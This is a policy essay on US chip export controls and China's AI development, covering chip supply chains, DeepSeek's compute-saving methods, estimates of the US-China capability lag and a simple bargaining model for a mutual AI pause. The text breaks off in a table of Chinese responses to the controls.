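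### Governing AI through a second supply chain

Proposals to monitor AI development often start from the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. If every such chip came from TSMC and contained HBM from one of three suppliers, inspectors could count chips at a few factories and compare the count with what data centres reported. That count would include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but not Ascend chips made from Chinese parts.

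The United States would also lose some of its means of enforcement. It could require Nvidia to build location checks into its chips, as the proposed Chip Security Act would, but Huawei would have no reason to obey. A threat to cut off chips would also put little pressure on a developer that no longer needed them.

Huawei's share of world output is small, but its output for 2026 has more than four times the rated power of 200,000 H100s. The cluster that trained Grok 4 had 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. A treaty that counted only American-designed chips could therefore miss several training runs of that size, if Chinese developers could make Ascend chips work together on such a scale.

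Verification would still be possible. SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors and CXMT makes most of its HBM, so inspectors would again have only a few places to watch. But the Chinese government would have to let them in, whereas the United States and its partners can collect information from TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron without China's consent. Huawei's own network of factories, which Patel and colleagues say includes many shell companies, would make a complete count harder.

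Checks on finished models could fill part of the gap. DePue's method shows that outsiders can sometimes identify training hardware without entering a data centre, but it needs published weights. Researchers must also know how each chip and its software arrange the initial weights, so every new chip family adds work. A developer could defeat the method by creating the initial weights on a different machine. The US official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of its American chips.

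Huawei's chips still use foreign memory, so analysts have used sales records from Samsung and its distributors to estimate how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. As Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaces it, outsiders will have fewer records from which to estimate Huawei's output.

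## Does a restriction make developers scale less?

Chinese developers have trained most of their leading models with far less compute than the largest American models used, and they have worked hard to get more out of each chip. But they are still trying to scale, and Tencent and Alibaba both increased their spending sharply in 2026.

"Scaling less" can mean training models with less compute, getting more capability from each chip, or abandoning scaling as a strategy. Training with less compute limits what a developer can build, and greater efficiency partly offsets this limit. A developer would stop wanting more chips only if it abandoned scaling.

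### Training compute in China and the United States

Epoch AI estimates the compute behind well-known models and publishes their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It calls its compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10<sup>24</sup> operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
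| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and training Grok 4 took about 120 times as much. None of the three Chinese models used as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, so Chinese models improved despite small training runs.

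Developers sometimes keep training runs small for reasons other than a shortage of chips. OpenAI had plenty of chips when it trained gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights, on about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, close to what the Chinese developers used. Small models are cheaper to run, and Chinese companies would have had less money for large ones even without the controls. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as training GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower.

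In July 2026, Moonshot moved to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), up from about one trillion in Kimi K2, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Until then, developers of open models had mostly stayed near one trillion and put their extra compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

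Kimi K3's parameter count is a poor measure of its training compute, because the model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. DePue estimates that its training used 4,500 Blackwell chips, far fewer than the 200,000 GPUs in Grok 4's cluster. Moonshot had scaled up as far as it could, but it was still short of compute after the launch and had to stop taking new subscribers for a while.

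### Tencent's account of the shortage

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has described the effect of the controls to investors several times. In November 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*, he said Tencent had been the first company to order the H800 and had enough chips for its Hunyuan model. He planned to use the chips more efficiently and move inference to weaker ones, so that Tencent could keep the best for training.

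In 2025 Lau still sounded unconcerned about chip supply. RCR Wireless' *Tencent Cloud expands support for Chinese AI chips* (2025) reports that Tencent had secured enough processors for training and had "many options" for inference. But Tencent also said that year that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business, because it was using chips it could otherwise have rented to customers.

Lau's account changed after the remote access rule of November 2026. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports him saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models. The article also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that chips in overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

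Tencent expected less harm to its cloud revenue. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the cloud business mainly ran inference and that Tencent's newer models needed a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Executives have a reason to reassure investors, so Mitchell's forecast deserves some caution. Lau's admission that training would slow is more credible because it was bad news for investors.

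The company's spending gives no sign that it is scaling less. It invested 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and another 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter. Lau expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run, which would delay their scaling until those chips were available.

### Induced innovation

Economists use the term "induced innovation" for the search for ways to save a scarce input. John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors have more reason to look for methods that use less of it. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan later used the idea to explain why farming developed differently in Japan and the United States. Japan had little land and developed crops that yielded more per hectare, while the United States had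 few farm workers for its land and developed machinery.

The theory predicts that AI developers who lack chips will look harder for algorithms that save compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a reason to expect them to try riskier methods too. A company about to start an enormous training run may prefer a familiar method because it would lose a lot if an untested one failed, while a company with fewer chips may have to take the risk.

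Induced innovation means that scarcity changes the direction of research, which does not imply more innovation overall. AI research also requires the scarce input, chips. A Japanese plant breeder could test a new rice variety on a small plot, but an AI researcher may need thousands of chips to test whether a method still works in a large model. A restriction therefore makes efficient methods more valuable but also harder to discover.

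### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek-V3 is the most commonly cited example of innovation under scarcity. Its technical report describes three main savings, in the model's expert layers, attention memory and arithmetic precision.

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. In a conventional model, every token uses all the parameters. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek split the largest part into one "expert" that every token uses and 256 others, and trained a small routing program to send each token to eight of those 256. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would in a conventional model of that size. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

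The attention part of each layer lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a new one. To avoid repeating work, the model stores numbers for every token it has read, and these can take up much of a chip's memory when the text is long. With ordinary attention, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained it to store a compressed version of 576 numbers and recover what it needs from those, which helps most in inference. Many other models already save memory by sharing stored numbers between parts of the attention layer, so V3's advantage over them is smaller than its advantage over ordinary attention.

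DeepSeek also did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The H800 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and each number takes half the space. Fewer bits mean larger rounding errors, which can build up and ruin a training run. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

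As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), close to Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A conventional model with all 671 billion parameters active would have needed about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the same tokens, nearly as many as GPT-5, although it would probably have been more capable than V3.

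Only some of these methods look like a response to US controls. By 2020, when Google had no shortage of chips, it had trained GShard, a model with sparse expert layers and more than 600 billion parameters. Nvidia had built support for 8-bit arithmetic into the Hopper generation. The clearest response to the controls is in how V3 moves data. To work around the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and had the chips calculate while data was in transit.

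Other Chinese developers have taken sparse expert layers further. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in the same family of designs as V3. Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, about 3%, compared with 5.5% for V3. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. With K3, Moonshot was therefore trying to scale up and save compute in the same model.

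### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of H800 use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The estimate covers the final training run, which took 2,048 chips a little under two months.

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 leaves out salaries, data, and all the earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its report. It also leaves out the price of the hardware. At the H100's launch price, 2,048 chips would have cost about $70 million. The figure also excludes the later training of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, which started from V3.

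The research left out of V3's $5.6 million figure was probably a large expense. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. V3's final run was cheap compared with those of similar American models, but a new company would have to spend more than $5.6 million to develop such a model from scratch.

### How many chips does research need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, he read the original paper and estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

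The requirements varied greatly. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the basic design of modern language models, used one machine with eight Nvidia chips from 2016 for all its training. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, because the researchers had to test it on a large cluster.

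Barnett then simulated a limit on compute by counting how many of the innovations would have fit under it. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

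Those limits are much stricter than anything China faces, which makes the result look strong, but the simulation leaves out most research work. It counts only the experiments in successful papers, while a laboratory also uses compute on failed ideas and on checking that good ones still work at a larger scale. Barnett acknowledges both omissions. He also points out an error in the other direction, since researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

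The simulation also treats each experiment separately. A laboratory with eight H100s might have been able to develop any one of 18 innovations, but it could not have worked on all of them at once. A chip shortage can slow research by making experiments wait, even if each one would fit on the available hardware. So Barnett's result does not refute Ryan Greenblatt's view that experiment compute is a main driver of algorithmic progress.

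The number of operations required also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute. If current trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies have more than that, but many universities and small firms do not.

Most famous AI methods came from companies with abundant compute. Epoch AI gives the examples of the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, which Google and OpenAI developed. DeepSeek has also contributed many, including five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

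### Did the controls push China towards efficient and open models?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) links US policy to more use of open AI software in China and more research there on saving compute. Open models suit a country that fears losing access to foreign technology, because anyone who has the weights can keep running and adapting them.

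To study the use of open software, they counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made their own copies of AI projects. They compared the weeks before and after four US policy events, three of which were export controls. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for developers they associated with China, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 for those they associated with the United States. They also compared AI projects with other software to remove changes that affected all coding activity.

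The weakest part of the design is that it separates the countries by time of day. Jin and colleagues assigned every event up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study did too, its "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York, so an increase in European interest would look like a Chinese response to export controls.

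Other events could also have caused the increase. For example, DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within the five weeks the study examined after that month's controls. The fourth policy event, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, mainly subsidised American chip factories, so it is an odd test of what happens when China loses access to chips.

The evidence on research has different weaknesses. Jin and colleagues counted papers on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices, then tracked China's count relative to the American one after the third quarter of 2022. They used the number of papers rather than their share of all AI research. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so its count could have risen relative to the American one even if Chinese researchers' interests had not changed. The sample also starts in 2022, too late to show whether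 the trend began before the controls.

The study therefore can't establish that the controls caused either change, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. The direction of their results fits induced innovation. A better test would use developers' actual locations, measure the share of research on efficiency, and compare China with countries that had similar AI industries but no restrictions.

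### Effective compute and the lag formula

Researchers estimate how far efficiency can make up for missing chips by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer has a tenth of its rival's physical compute but its algorithms are three times as efficient, it has 30% of the rival's effective compute.

A simple formula turns a compute gap into a capability lag. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and both start with the same algorithms. The follower's physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and its algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, so its effective compute grows by g × a. After T years it has grown by (g × a)<sup>T</sup>. The follower reaches the leader's starting level when this equals R, and taking logarithms gives:

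T = ln R / ln(g × a)

With R = 10 and g = a = 3, T is ln 10 / ln 9, or about 1.05 years. The table gives T in months for this and other cases.

| Leader's advantage (R) | Growth in compute (g) | Growth in efficiency (a) | Lag (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 12.6 months |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 9.6 months |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 25.2 months |
| 3.6 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 months |

These inputs are illustrative. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency matches the estimate Barnett uses, but that estimate is very uncertain, and nobody knows the growth in compute available to Chinese developers.

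Doubling the yearly growth in efficiency shortens the lag by only three months. If a restriction stopped the follower's compute from growing at all, the lag would double to more than two years (third row). A restriction that only cuts the follower's compute once is less damaging than one that keeps it from growing.

Greenblatt suggests that well-enforced controls could cut Chinese companies' compute by a factor of three. Under the formula, with g × a = 9, a threefold cut adds exactly six months to the lag, whatever the original gap. Suppose the cut raised R from 3.3 to 10. To win back the six months through faster research alone, the follower would have to increase its efficiency about 22-fold a year instead of threefold. A one-time threefold efficiency gain that the leader did not share would also win back the six months, and is much easier to imagine.

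The last row works backwards from a lag of seven months, which is close to what researchers have measured. That lag implies that the leader has about 3.6 times as much compute, well below the roughly ninefold difference between the two countries' total compute at the end of 2025. This may be because American companies divide their chips among more developers and use more of them for inference, or because Chinese companies have ways to catch up that the formula leaves out.

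One of these is copying. A follower can read published methods, hire people who know unpublished ones, or learn from a rival's product that something is possible. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, because companies with more compute copy too, and because testing a new method and running the training take months.

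Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, may help more. Epoch roughly guesses that it could reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably not by ten. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. If distillation made each unit of the follower's compute worth 2.8 units, a tenfold compute gap would produce the same seven-month lag as a 3.6-fold gap without distillation. The measured lag alone therefore can't show whether the compute gap is 3.6-fold or tenfold.

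Leakage also makes R uncertain. Smuggled chips may account for about a third of China's compute. Ignoring them would make R 1.5 times its true value and the predicted lag about two months too long. Ignoring chips rented abroad would increase the error.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates for 2026 run from about three to eight months.

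The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the longest of these when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found that the gap was widening, while an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. DeepSeek's own tests had placed V4 Pro close to the American models of the time.

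Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models shrank in July because of Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had fallen from 6–9 months to 3–5. A pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), calculated a preliminary ECI score for K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and found that American models had passed that score 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights, many of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

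Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

The gap was also large in cyberattacks. UK and US government testers asked K3 to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, and it never gained full control of the target program. The best American models did so in 20 cases on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

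Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. Stanford's AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. These percentages are differences in test scores and can't be converted directly into time. On a test where both models score near the maximum, a gap of 3% could represent many months of progress.

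Release dates can also mislead, because a lag based on them will be too short if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release finished models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The companies released those models in September.

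The lag also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. The estimates above measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, while the formula predicts how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. scaling01's trend line had Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release and about twice the backward-looking gap.

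By most of these measures, the lag has not clearly grown since the controls began. This is weak evidence that the controls don't work, because the lag might have shrunk without them, and chips bought before a ban keep working for years. But it shows that Chinese developers have so far kept their effective compute growing at close to the American rate. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has warned that the gap may actually be widening, and Epoch AI expects planned American data centres to make it hard for China to catch up over the next two or three years.

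### Would less scaling be safer?

Training compute is an unreliable guide to danger, although people who worry about very capable AI may welcome anything that makes developers use less of it. Kimi K2 Thinking used less than half of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, yet it is much more capable than GPT-4, which used about twice the threshold. When developers train more efficiently, more models fall below a fixed threshold, and regulators who rely on it will miss some of the capable ones.

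Kimi K3 shows a similar problem with safeguards. It did much worse than the best American models on the cyber tests. If a chip shortage is part of the reason, the shortage has reduced a dangerous ability. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and in one of ten attempts it took over a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would let other people run the model without the company's supervision.

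Efficiency gains also spread to developers with more chips. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that doubles efficiency, and an American company with ten times the compute adopts it, R stays at ten but both have twice as much effective compute. At the growth rates in the example, that puts each almost four months ahead of where it would have been. Some methods, including the Transformer according to Epoch AI, save more in larger training runs, so they would help the American company more.

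American developers can learn from Chinese work. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese open models in their papers, although American patents almost never do. It is much harder to know whether the controls have increased the total supply of new methods. If Greenblatt is right about experiments, the controls have reduced that supply, and progress is slower in both countries.

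Efficiency gains made during a restriction can also cause capability to jump when chips return. Suppose a restriction cuts a developer's compute to a third and leads it to find methods 1.5 times as efficient as those it would otherwise have had. During the restriction, its effective compute is half of what it would have been. If the restriction ends and its compute fully recovers, its effective compute triples, to 50% above what it would have been without the restriction. At a growth rate of nine times a year, tripling would normally take six months. Here it could happen as fast as the developer can install the chips and train a model on them.

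The jump would be smaller if rivals had already copied the methods, because the methods would then give the developer no advantage. Some of the methods may also be of little use once chips are plentiful. For example, DeepSeek limits how much data it sends between servers, which would be unnecessary with better-connected chips.

The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong would add almost a third to the compute China had at the end of 2025. At the same ninefold growth rate, that equals about six weeks of progress for the country as a whole, but a single company that received most of the chips would gain much more. If Beijing and Washington let chips in gradually, capability would rise over several generations of models, and outside testers could examine each one before the next arrived.

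## Does a restriction keep rivals under pressure or speed up the race?

US restrictions have left Chinese developers short of chips, but neither government is known to have offered to trade looser controls for limits on AI development. US officials have mostly treated the American lead as a reason to keep going, and China has answered several of the controls by restricting its own exports.

A restriction can put a rival under pressure in three ways, two of which help the country that imposes it. It leaves the rival with fewer resources, and it can weaken the rival's bargaining position, because a country that expects to lose a race gains more from an agreement to stop. But it also gives the rival a stronger motive to catch up, which works against the country that imposed the restriction.

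A chip restriction affects a rival country's AI companies sooner than its chip production. A company like Tencent notices a shortage within months, when a training run has to wait. A government that decides to catch up pays for memory factories and lithography research, which may take a decade to produce competitive chips. A restriction can therefore work well for several years and still leave the rival stronger in the end.

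How much the later effect matters depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that if progress is accelerating towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), the United States should tighten controls throughout the chip supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepts that the answer depends on whether this is happening, but argues for looser controls because AI progress seemed to have stalled. The best American models' results in July's cyberattack tests have since made that premise look weak.

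### Room to slow down

One argument for restriction is that a country well ahead of its rival has time to be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, allowing them to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

Some safety measures require very little lead over rivals. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the safety laws then under discussion in the United States, which would make companies publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. With that added cost, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as its Chinese rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

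A complete stop would end the lead much faster. Chinese developers trailed American ones by an average of seven months in measurements through 2025, so they would roughly have caught up if American developers had stopped improving their models for that long.

Tighter controls would add less to China's lag than their supporters might hope. The Institute for Progress expected rented data centres abroad to supply a third of China's compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling to supply another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Losing both sources would leave China with about two-fifths less compute. If Chinese developers' effective compute grows ninefold a year, that loss would add just under three months to their lag. The delay would be longer if the controls also slowed that growth.

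Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers for the same scarce chips, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. Nvidia had the opposite interest, and at one point asked to sell its Blackwell chips to China, The Straits Times reports. Jensen Huang and Amodei could both be right, because Huang's warning that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers is about the motive to catch up, while Amodei's is about resources.

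### Leverage for a pause

Supporters of export controls also see them as a way to get China to agree to a mutual pause in AI development. They argue that a government will accept a pause only if it expects racing to turn out worse, and that China would have less to gain from an agreement if the United States gave it equal access to chips first. They compare this to arms control, in which countries give up weapons as part of a treaty and not before it. They add that the controls have already done diplomatic harm, which easing them would not undo.

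Critics reply that an agreement needs trust as well as leverage. Economic and military power already give the United States plenty of leverage over China, but the two governments have little trust in each other. Gaining leverage while losing trust could therefore make an agreement less likely. The critics also doubt that the diplomatic damage is permanent. A country that reverses a hostile act should be trusted more than one that continues it, though perhaps less than one that never committed it.

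Trust between the United States and China can evidently recover from worse than chip controls, but that recovery took decades. Their soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. With AI, a government may have only a few years, so this history is a poor guide to what it could achieve.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of product an AI chip is. Supporters compare it to a fighter jet or nuclear technology, which countries routinely withhold from rivals. Critics compare it to oil or steel, which armies need but civilians mostly use, and point out that governments usually reserve embargoes on such goods for outcast states. If China already faces some of an outcast's penalties, it has a little less reason to avoid acts that would bring the rest, such as invading a neighbour, though this effect would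 be very hard to measure.

Chips work as leverage only if Washington can make a promise that Beijing believes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy inconsistent, because the president relaxed controls while Congress tried to tighten them. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to doubt a promise of chips next year.

A sale is also hard to reverse if the buyer breaks the agreement. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends renting out chips in American or allied data centres instead of selling them, because the operator can vet customers and watch for prohibited training runs. In a bargain over AI, the operator could also switch off rented chips, though China would dislike depending on them for that reason.

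Access to American chips also gives the United States leverage over the Chinese government only if that government wants them. A congressional committee found that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government let in only small batches. Control over chips therefore gives the United States a good deal of leverage over Alibaba and ByteDance, but much less over the Chinese government, which is trying to make them buy Huawei's chips.

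### A small model of the bargain

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what the bargaining argument assumes about the leader. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country, losing it or suffering an AI disaster is worth 0, and a mutual pause is worth 40 to each side. If racing carries a 30% chance of disaster and the two countries are otherwise equally likely to win, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 to each, so both prefer the pause.

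Now suppose a restriction raises the leader's chance of winning, if there is no disaster, to 80%. Racing is then worth 56 to the leader and 14 to the rival. The rival wants a pause much more than before, as supporters of the controls expect, but the leader no longer wants one.

| Leader's chance of winning without a disaster | Chance of disaster | Value of racing to leader | Value of racing to rival | Who prefers the pause? |
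|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 35 | 35 | Both |
| 80% | 30% | 56 | 14 | Only the rival |
| 80% | 50% | 40 | 10 | The rival; the leader is indifferent |
| 80% | 60% | 32 | 8 | Both |

With an 80% chance of winning, the leader prefers a pause again only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 50%. At a 30% risk of disaster, it prefers a pause only if its chance of winning is below about 57%. The leader is therefore more willing to stop when it fears disaster more or when its lead is smaller. By keeping the lead larger, a restriction makes the leader less willing to stop.

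Unequal terms could save the agreement. In the second row, racing is worth a combined 70 to the two countries, and the pause is worth 80. A pause worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the rival would suit both better than racing. For example, they might freeze their AI systems at current levels, which would leave the leader ahead. Offering the rival chips would instead improve the rival's terms, although the leader is the one who needs persuading.

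The model can also include trust. Suppose a country that keeps to the pause while the other cheats gets 0. At even odds, each side must be at least 87.5% confident that the pause will hold, because 0.875 × 40 = 35. A rival whose chance of winning has fallen to 20% needs only 35% confidence. A restriction may therefore reduce both China's trust in the United States and the trust China needs to accept a pause. The United States, as the leader, would have to be 80% confident that China would not cheat, even if it put the chance of disaster at 60%.

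A restriction could also make the race more dangerous, for example if the rival skipped safety tests to make up for lost time. If the chance of disaster rose from 30% to 40%, racing with an 80% chance of winning would be worth 48 to the leader, still more than the 35 at even odds, but the combined value to the two countries would fall from 70 to 60. A government that considers only its own prospects could therefore choose a restriction that makes disaster more likely.

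These results depend heavily on the assumption that second place is worth nothing. If it were worth 30, racing at even odds would be worth 45.5 to each side and neither would want the pause. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that Chinese leaders can tolerate being a year or two behind because they expect to win by using AI widely in factories, robots and weapons. If so, a chip restriction gives them less reason to negotiate than it does in the model.

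### Would China accept less than equal limits?

Critics of the controls think China would reject a pause that left it permanently behind. The Communist Party teaches that foreign powers exploited China for a century because the country was technologically backward, and the Party has promised that this will not happen again. If the critics are right, an agreement would have to set the same limit for both countries. The United States would then have to wait for China to catch up or give up some of its own capability, and it would sacrifice more either way if its lead were larger.

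Nuclear arms control partly supports this view. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the technology and offered to give up its own bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its programme while the Americans still had theirs. It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers.

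The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The treaty let both sides keep building weapons, so they could agree on a shared danger without settling who would be stronger. An agreement on AI incidents or testing would resemble this treaty more than a general pause would.

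Another objection concerns how people argue for controls. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) attacked the Trump administration for scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule. He thinks it is a mistake to put beating China ahead of humanity's survival, but wrote that a government with that priority should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He saw a habit of deciding that a slide into a race is inevitable and then growing impatient with anyone who doesn't join in. He asked why anyone should urge a government that wants to race to correct its mistakes.

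Another commenter, orthonormal, defended the essay as a conditional argument. On this reading, Zvi was showing people who wanted the United States to build superintelligence first that their own goal required chip controls. He also believed that controls made sense for people who wanted nobody to build it soon.

That defence works better against the charge of inconsistency than against Ngo's worry about the result. A government that adopts controls to win has no reason to give them up for a pause. In the model, the leader with 80% odds sees little chance of disaster. The controls could still be useful to a later government with different aims, if the lead lasted that long.

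Thane Ruthenis agreed with Ngo and went further, arguing that China was content to follow and would race only if American companies convinced it there was a race. He conceded that control of the chip supply would make a worldwide ban on advanced AI easier to negotiate or enforce, but said he would give that up to delay such AI by a few years. A commenter called sanxiyn disputed his picture of China, noting that DeepSeek's founder had set out to overcome Chinese companies' reluctance to innovate.

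### What the United States did with its lead

The US government has not used the lead to slow AI development. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

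Some American politicians want to slow AI development, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party won both chambers in the November elections. But analysts expect the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls, so the American lead could grow whether or not anyone uses it to slow down.

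It is harder to tell what the companies have done with the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI may have held back some finished models in 2026. A company that delays a model or halts training after a safety problem may be using part of the lead, or it may be fixing a fault that it would have had to fix even if China were right behind it.

Competition within the United States also limits how much of the lead over China any one company can use. If Anthropic stopped for seven months, Chinese developers might only catch up with it, but OpenAI and Google would be far ahead. American companies could use the full seven months only if they slowed down together or the government made them.

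### How China responded to each change

China has often retaliated when Washington tightened the controls, but it has not relaxed its own policy in the same way when Washington loosened them.

| US action | Chinese response | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first broad chip controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December | Other disputes over trade and Taiwan |
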